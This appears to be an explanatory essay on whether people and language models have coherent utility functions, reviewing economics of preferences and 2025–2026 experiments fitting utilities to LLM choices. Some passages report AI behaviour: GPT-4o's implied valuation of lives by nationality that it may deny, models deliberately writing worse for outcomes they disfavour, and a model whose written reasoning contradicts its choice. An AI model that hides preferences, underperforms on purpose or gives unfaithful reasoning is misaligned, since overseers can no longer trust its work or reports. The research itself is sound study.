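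We might instead look for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify each network's task from its internal numbers. The program did no better than chance, which they attribute to the many ways a network can perform the same task. But these networks only sorted data points into classes, and the program was given only their raw numbers, so the result is weak evidence about systems that plan and act. A goal may also depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese.

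Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, and that several different goals can be equally valid descriptions if each predicts well in its own context. They recommend observing systems in realistic simulations instead of trying to detect their goals. They accept that the measures may still be useful if people state their assumptions clearly.

The score still isn't arbitrary, because the mouse's behaviour determines it once the observer has chosen the features and the utility function. Two people who make the same choices will both give the mouse 0.69, and neither can make a randomly moving mouse score that highly for cheese.

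### Short descriptions that aren't goals

A utility function can predict a system's behavior accurately and concisely without describing what the system wants. For example, a ray of light passing from air into water bends so that it takes the quickest path between two points. This one rule replaces a long list of angles for air, water and glass, but hardly anyone thinks that light wants to arrive quickly.

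The same may be true of more complicated systems. Language models are large neural networks that calculate which word is likely to come next. It might be possible to write down a fairly short function of the network's internal numbers that the network minimises with every calculation. But if the model was writing the part of a jealous husband, this function might predict every word without containing anything that corresponds to jealousy or to the husband's goals.

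A complete theory of the brain might similarly predict every movement of a politician's hands without mentioning power or prestige. We describe politicians as seeking power because we think in those terms and the description works. To learn about a system's goals, we therefore need a function that is both short and about the kinds of things the system could want. We can assess the first condition mathematically, but to apply the second, we need some idea of the system's goals before we start.

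### A coherent goal beneath incoherent choices

People whose choices contradict each other may still have consistent preferences that mistakes prevent them from acting on. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to recover such preferences *preference purification*. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, and illustrate the difficulty with a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first, then decided whether to sell it at each of the same prices. Both groups could go home with the same things, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second.

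People seem to mind losing a mug more than they enjoy gaining one. In the experiment, people giving up a mug valued it at $7.12, while people getting one valued it at $3.12. It is hard to see why the prospect of losing a mug should double its value, but we can't tell from the experiment whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel avoid choosing between them. As Infante and colleagues describe their method, it separates the objects someone can choose from the circumstances of the choice, such as whether they already own the mug. It keeps only the preferences that stay the same in all circumstances. Suppose a student values the mug at $3.50 when choosing and $7 when selling. In both cases, they prefer the mug to $3 and $8 to the mug. But they prefer $5 to the mug when choosing and the mug to $5 when selling, so the method leaves the mug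 and $5 unranked.

The method has turned a contradiction into a preference gap, which we can represent with a set of utility functions that assign the mug values from $3.50 to $7, but not with a single function. To narrow the range, Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices made when something impaired the person's attention or ability to process information. This would work for a student who misread the prices, but it is less helpful here because neither way of asking seems to impair anyone's attention.

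It can also be unclear which circumstances are the bad ones. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a snack for the following week. They chose unhealthy snacks more often in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than just after lunch. Hunger may have distorted the afternoon choices, which would be a reason to discard them. But if the snack will also arrive in the late afternoon, a hungry person may have a better idea of how much they will enjoy it.

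### Modelling the mistakes

Other economists try to recover a complete utility function by describing the mistakes mathematically. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but some of the answers conflict. The researchers propose fitting a model in which people misjudge probabilities and give extra weight to losses. The doctor then removes both biases from the model and maximises the expected value of the utility function that remains.

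In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the researchers have assumed a planner, and the reward follows from it. A different planner can give a different reward. If the student counts losses double, the mug is worth $3.50 to them, and they ask $7 because selling it is a loss. If they instead count things they don't yet own at half their value, the mug is worth $7 and they would give up only $3.50 to get it, so both models predict the same two prices.

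The assumed planner can even affect how strong a preference seems. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* describes *decision field theory*, a psychological model in which attention moves between the possible results of a choice. Each moment of attention adds support to one option, and the person chooses the first option whose support reaches a threshold. In one of the post's examples, action A yields 200 if one event happens and −200 if another does, while action B yields −500 in the first case and 500 in the second. Thinking about the first event therefore favours A by 700, and thinking about the second favours B by the same amount.

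Suppose the second event has a probability of 60%, and 60% of the person's thoughts are about it. Someone in a hurry chooses after a single thought and picks B 60% of the time. Someone with more time waits until one action is ahead by three thoughts, and picks B about 77% of the time (1/(1 + (0.4/0.6)³)). The payoffs are the same for both people, and only the amount of thinking differs. But an observer who uses the logistic model will infer that the difference in utility between the actions is three times as large for the second person, since log(0.77/0.23) is about three times log(0.6/0.4).

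The post recommends models like this over utility functions for describing people. A commenter replies that economists predict a great deal with much simpler assumptions, such as people buying less of something when its price rises, and doubts that laboratory tests justify the extra complexity. The simpler model may be enough for predicting sales, but it is riskier for deciding what someone really wants, because we may mistake their way of thinking for part of their goal.

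Armstrong's programme for synthesising a person's preferences into a utility function uses, as well as choices, the judgements people make when they imagine two situations and consider one better, and their views about their own preferences, such as a wish not to crave cake. When these conflict, rules for weighing them determine the result. As with the hundred simulations of someone's views on population ethics, the evidence doesn't settle the rules, so designers have to choose some of them. The programme produces a complete utility function where Bernheim and Rangel would leave gaps, but the function is partly a construction, and the person need not have had it beforehand.

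### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues think that preference purification depends on an implausible picture of the mind, in which a person is a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's decisions before they become actions. Purification is then an attempt to infer the agent's preferences from the distorted actions. But psychologists have found no such agent, and consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

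The critics test the idea with an imaginary person called Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, an imaginary person who has the same feelings as Joe but perfect information, attention, memory, intelligence and self-control. Supporters of purification say SuperReasoner's choices would reveal what Joe really wants.

SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he has a preference gap, and he makes no error of reasoning if he follows the inclination he shares with Joe towards whatever is at the front. His choices may therefore depend on how the counter is arranged, just as Joe's do.

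If we insisted that a rational person must rank everything, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, and we couldn't discover which one he would invent. Infante and colleagues argue that such a ranking is hardly one Joe already has. Savage faced a similar problem when his first answers to Allais's questions were inconsistent. His axioms required him to change one of them, but didn't determine which.

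The argument doesn't apply to every mistake. Some customers fail to choose the cheapest of several tariffs for identical electricity. Infante and colleagues accept that we can call this a mistake, because we can safely assume that people would rather pay less. The argument also does little to undermine Bernheim and Rangel's cautious method, because that method ranks options only where a person's remaining choices agree.

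In their reply to Hausman, *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. If purified preferences only have to be structurally rational, no perfect reasoner has to exist inside anyone, which answers the psychological objection. But there are often several ways to make incoherent preferences coherent. Maurice, for example, could give up any one of his three, so someone still needs a reason to prefer one change to another.

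### Values that someone could change

Even if we found the right utility function for a person or machine, we might not know how to change what they do. *Descriptive vs. specifiable values* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022) distinguishes two purposes for describing an agent's values. *Descriptive* values summarise the direction in which an agent pushes the world. They are enough if we want to help it, because we can push in the same direction.

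*Specifiable* values are ones that we could set. To find them, we need to know why the agent has its present values rather than others, what would make it keep them, and how we could change the agent, or the process that created it, so that it pushed the world in a different direction. We can't learn any of this from the mouse's score of 0.69. The score supports the prediction that the mouse will go towards the cheese, but it doesn't help us make the mouse seek water.

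The two kinds of values coincide most clearly in a machine that contains an explicit utility function and searches for the actions that score highest. We can redirect the machine by replacing that function. The thermostat's dial works in a similar way. Benson-Tilsen doubts that people have any such part. They have many built-in influences on their behaviour, but these don't fully make up what we call their values.

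He adds that even the machine with an explicit function has to learn the description of the world that the function scores. What it learns might change what it pursues, as when de Blanc's agent discovered a fifth cell in its corridor.

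## Tests of utility functions on language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, change one word and ask again, and sometimes read the numbers inside the model while it answers. In 2025 and 2026, several teams used such experiments to test whether language models have utility functions.

### Fitting a utility to each outcome

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes to cancel out any bias towards one letter. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they focused on pairs that seemed close in utility and on outcomes they had asked about less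 often.

They then fitted a random-utility model. Each outcome X has an average utility μ(X) and a variance σ²(X), which measures how much its utility fluctuates:

P(X over Y) = Φ([μ(X) − μ(Y)] / √(σ²(X) + σ²(Y))).

The formula uses Φ, the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, instead of the logistic curve. Suppose X has an average utility of 1 and Y has 0. The formula predicts that the model will choose X 84% of the time if both variances are 0.5, and 69% of the time if both are 2.

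The researchers tested 23 models from 2023 and 2024. Eighteen were open models, from families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, and five were proprietary: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2. The more capable models, as measured by the general-knowledge test MMLU, chose the same outcome more consistently when the question was repeated or reordered, and they produced fewer cycles. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but fewer than 1% did for the largest models. The utilities fitted to more capable models were also better at predicting choices that the researchers had left out of the fit.

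Some of the questions involved lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes as models became more capable. This also held when the model had to judge the odds itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to an average of the utilities of individual candidates winning.

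These results are good evidence that utility functions fit the models' answers and predict their answers to other questions of the same kind, but weaker evidence that the models' preferences are complete.

### What a forced choice leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness. But when a model must answer "A" or "B", its answer can't show a preference gap, and a gap can disappear from the results in at least two ways.

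Suppose a language model, like the person torn between law and music, prefers the legal career A to A-minus but can't rank either against the musical career B. If it answers questions about B at random, it will choose B half the time against each legal career. The random-utility model can reproduce this almost perfectly. If we give A an average utility of 1, A-minus 0 and B 0.5, with a variance of 0.05 for each legal career and 25 for B, the formula predicts that the language model will choose A over A-minus 99.9% of the time, A over B 54% of the time, and B over A-minus 54% of the time. The language model's inability to rank music against law now looks like random variation in the value of music, and the averages rank music between the two legal careers.

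The model could instead settle every hard case by choosing the more secure career. It would then always choose A over A-minus and either of them over B. These answers would be perfectly decisive, contain no cycles and fit a utility function exactly, but the ranking of law above music would come from a rule the model uses when a question forces a choice. A larger model may be more decisive because it ranks more outcomes, or because it answers more consistently when it has no ranking.

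In *Utility Engineering*, researchers asked GPT-4o to choose between saving different numbers of lives in different countries. They fitted a curve to its choices for each country and calculated that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly. The calculation would produce an exchange rate whether GPT-4o has a hidden ranking of nationalities or has no ranking and answers according to some other feature of the question, so the rate doesn't show which is true.

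A language model's choice between two options can depend on which one is labelled "A". When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both orders. The researchers conclude that the model expresses indifference by answering "A" every time, so they count that pattern as a 50–50 choice. They found that counting it this way made the utilities fit the choices better across a wide range of models.

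But we would also expect these three answers from a preference gap. We could apply the small-improvement test by offering $3,100. A model that was indifferent at $3,000 should take this offer in both orders.

A simple bias towards one letter would also explain the answers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a language model gives each possible next word or letter a score, called a *logit*, and picks higher-scoring ones more often. When the model chooses between two letters, the probabilities follow the logistic curve, with logits in place of utilities. If the letter A always gets a bonus of 1 to its logit, the model will choose A 73% of the time when the two options are identical. If one option is better by 3, the model will choose it 98% of the time when it is labelled A and 88% when it is labelled B. The bias matters most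 when the options are close in value.

A larger bonus for "A" could have made GPT-4o answer "A" in both orders at $3,000 without changing its answers at $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging over both orders removes most of such a bonus, so we would expect averaging to improve the fit even if GPT-4o was not using the letter to express anything.

### Making one option better in steps

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, apply an idea like the small-improvement test to newer models. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They had the model Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each of a set of statements from *Utility Engineering*, varying a single property, such as the quality of a generator. Each statement and its six variants form a "ladder". People reviewed the ladders, then the model GPT-5.5 checked that the steps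 were in a clear order, and 100 of the original 146 passed.

The researchers then compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 other statements, asking each question 20 times with the order reversed half the time. This gave 3,000 curves for each model, one for every combination of a ladder and a comparison statement. A curve passes if the model chooses each step at least as often as the one below it. The table lists the percentage that passed. "Reasoning" means the model works through the question in writing before it answers.

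| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2 | – |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1 | – |

The average is 59.5%. Larger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full-sized GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, especially the smallest, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with it.

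This doesn't directly contradict the trend in *Utility Engineering*, which came from older models that varied much more in size, some with only half a billion parameters. Ajayi and colleagues also point out that companies often train small models on the output of larger ones. They conjecture that this makes the small models more coherent, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of size.

The test is strict because a single dip anywhere in the seven steps makes a curve fail. If each of the six moves between steps had an independent 8% chance of a dip, about 61% of curves would pass. So a model with an average score may be getting more than nine in ten moves right.

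The test is also lenient, because a flat curve passes. If a model would rather cure a disease than own any generator, it will reject all seven generators, and the test won't show whether it prefers better ones. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose curves were notably flat. When Ajayi and colleagues tested statistically for a rising or falling trend, they found one in only 58% of Opus 4.6's curves with reasoning, compared with 77% for the average model. Reasoning also made such trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of their improvement may come from flatter curves.

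When the models compared steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Ajayi and colleagues therefore interpret a dip as a failure of transitivity, in which the model prefers A to B and the improved A to A, but B to the improved A.

A preference gap would also explain this pattern. Someone who can't rank law against music, but has to choose, might pick law at its original salary and music after law's salary rises slightly, even though they prefer the higher salary for law. The two choices between law and music weren't preferences, so there is no preference cycle. A forced choice can therefore make a gap look like a contradiction as well as a ranking.

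The models rarely split their answers evenly, so they weren't choosing at random. But a model whose answers depend on a statement's wording could give the same answer 20 times at one step and the opposite answer 20 times at the next. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that each comparison may trigger a different response to the framing. They also found more dips in ladders about religion and personal freedom than in those about life and species, which would make sense if models have more gaps where people's values conflict. But this evidence is thin, since only one ladder was about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

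Asking each question in several wordings would help distinguish real preferences from arbitrary answers, because real preferences should change less with the wording. Mazeika and colleagues did something similar with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them and changed the labels on the options, and the fitted utilities stayed highly correlated. However, the overall order of 500 outcomes can stay roughly the same even if the answers about many close pairs change.

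Despite the dips, a statement's position on its ladder helps predict the language model's choices. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple model to 80% of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest. Given one answer in which the language model chose the ladder's statement and one in which it didn't, the fitted model assigned a higher probability of that choice to the first 91.8% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the steps, this fell to 66.4%. So a utility function that rises with each step is a good approximation, although it misses many details.

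*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses "incoherence" for a different quantity, the share of a model's errors that comes from random variation instead of a consistent bias. By that measure, a model that makes the same mistake every time is perfectly coherent, even if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random errors in arithmetic would count as incoherence even if the model had a clear ranking of outcomes.

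### Portfolios and gambles

Ladders only test whether a model prefers more of a good thing to less. Buchanan and Foster tested several axioms on choices between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. They tested twelve models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, all without reasoning. They read the logits of open models and estimated those of proprietary models from repeated answers.

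The models scored at or near the maximum on transitivity and on preferring a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk. Their preferences also changed smoothly as the researchers varied the numbers. The models did worse when a change should have made no difference. Moving a portfolio to a different position on the list could change the value a model attached to it. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two, although the order of preference was fairly stable.

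They also test the completeness axiom, but measure it by the probability that a model gives one of the permitted letters. A model that answered "A" half the time and "B" half the time would get a perfect score. This tests whether the model follows instructions, so a high score doesn't show that it can rank every pair of portfolios.

To describe the models' attitudes to risk, the researchers use the utility function

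V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The quantities in brackets are 0.0125 and 0.0544. The second portfolio is therefore better if β is below 0.07/0.0419, or about 1.67. An estimate of β from other choices lets us predict this one. Buchanan and Foster found that every model was averse to risk, but by different amounts, so the same menu could lead to different investments depending on which company's model was choosing. They caution that β may not describe behaviour outside this kind of problem.

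In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether several families of models, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3, satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't, and the researchers concluded that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements. But Buchanan and Foster found that such models almost never violated transitivity, perhaps because the questions they asked always involved the same two numbers. Some of the questions in *Sparks of Rationality* left the goal open to interpretation.

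With reasoning enabled, the small model Qwen3-4B came close to maximising expected money. It took a gamble when the average payout was higher than the guaranteed sum, and refused when the payout was lower. It showed little of people's typical aversion to losses. But it strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance, even when the two bets were supposed to be equally valuable on average.

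Some questions in *Sparks of Rationality* allow a third answer, "Indifferent". This makes the choice less forced, but it doesn't separate indifference from other reasons for not choosing. In one example, Qwen3-8B was offered $100 today or $105 tomorrow. It reasoned at length that the better option depended on an unknown interest rate, then answered "Indifferent". Adding a dollar to one option would test whether it was indifferent.

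### Will a model work for what it prefers?

All these tests use some of a model's choices to predict others. If a model's utilities describe its goals, they should also help to predict what it does when nobody is asking for its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing this by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, though these are still questions about what the model would choose. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

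In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models write better when an outcome they prefer depends on how well they write. They used seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices in four domains. Three were about saving lives (of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species), and the fourth was about political policies. The utilities predicted choices outside the fitted data with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

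The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese to English. The instructions described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the task and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

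Across 8,400 pairs, the judges preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

The judges could detect improvements in writing when they occurred. In another experiment, both prompts offered funding for a children's hospital, but one also urged the model to work hard. The judges preferred the writing produced with that prompt 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model a "world-class" writer or translator, instead of a "skilled" one, raised its win rate to 61.2%.

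The main result alone doesn't show that the models lack goals. A model that wants both outcomes and has no reason to save effort should do its best for each, even if it wants one much more than the other. But the models improved when urged to work hard, so they can't already have been doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman also compared entries written for high-ranked outcomes with entries written under ordinary instructions, which had easily lost to those written after the exhortation. The entries for high-ranked outcomes won only 48.6% of the time.

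The models may instead have treated the sponsor as fictional, so even a strong preference for the outcome would have given them no reason to try harder. However, the models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, which counts against this explanation. Even after the researchers removed outright refusals, the judges preferred these entries to entries with no outcome attached only 40.5% of the time. But developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful outcomes the researchers chose, and a model could have learned to respond badly to such descriptions without believing that anyone would fund the outcomes.

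So the utilities predict models' answers to more questions of the same kind, but not their effort. They may still predict other behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman, a study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, and they accept that preferences could affect behaviour in situations they haven't studied.

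### Looking for the utilities inside

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the models. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts the utility they had fitted to an outcome from the model's internal numbers as it reads about that outcome. In larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The models therefore contain information about how they will rank outcomes.

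But a probe can find information that a model doesn't use to make its choices. For example, it might detect how pleasant a description sounds, which could be correlated with the model's choices without causing them. Stronger evidence would come from changing the numbers that the probe reads and checking that the model's choices change to match.

Researchers can change a model's choices by further training. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer like a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have particular levels of risk aversion, and its choices then closely matched those levels. So people can specify these preferences as well as describe them. But both teams trained and tested the models on choices, and the writing experiments suggest that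 changing a model's choices may have little effect on how hard it works.

Logits are closer than fitted utilities to the mechanism that produces a model's answers, because they directly determine the probability of each answer. But a language model that picks words this way has logits whether or not its preferences are consistent. In the portfolio experiments, a logit belongs to the letter "A" in one particular question rather than to a portfolio. We could treat the logits as the portfolios' utilities if they changed only when the portfolios did, but the effects of order and irrelevant alternatives show that this condition holds only approximately.

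The reasoning that some models write before answering suggests another explanation for their consistency, which is that they may be applying a learned formula to questions that look like exercises. In an illustration from *Sparks of Rationality*, a model compares a guaranteed $5 with a 10% chance of $100, calculates that the gamble is worth $10 on average, and takes it. A model that does this every time will satisfy the axioms, even if it has no desire for money.

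Instructions can also change which preferences the model expresses. Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to pretend to be afraid, and it almost never gambled, even when the odds were strongly in its favour. Such instructions only modestly reduced the model's compliance with the axioms. A utility function fitted under one set of instructions may therefore describe a role the model is playing, and different instructions may require a different function.

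The written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide either. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-8B a choice between $20 and $30, it wrote that an AI can't receive money, so the right answer was probably "Indifferent". It then chose the $30. A utility function that increases with money predicts this choice, but it doesn't explain why the choice contradicted the model's written conclusion.
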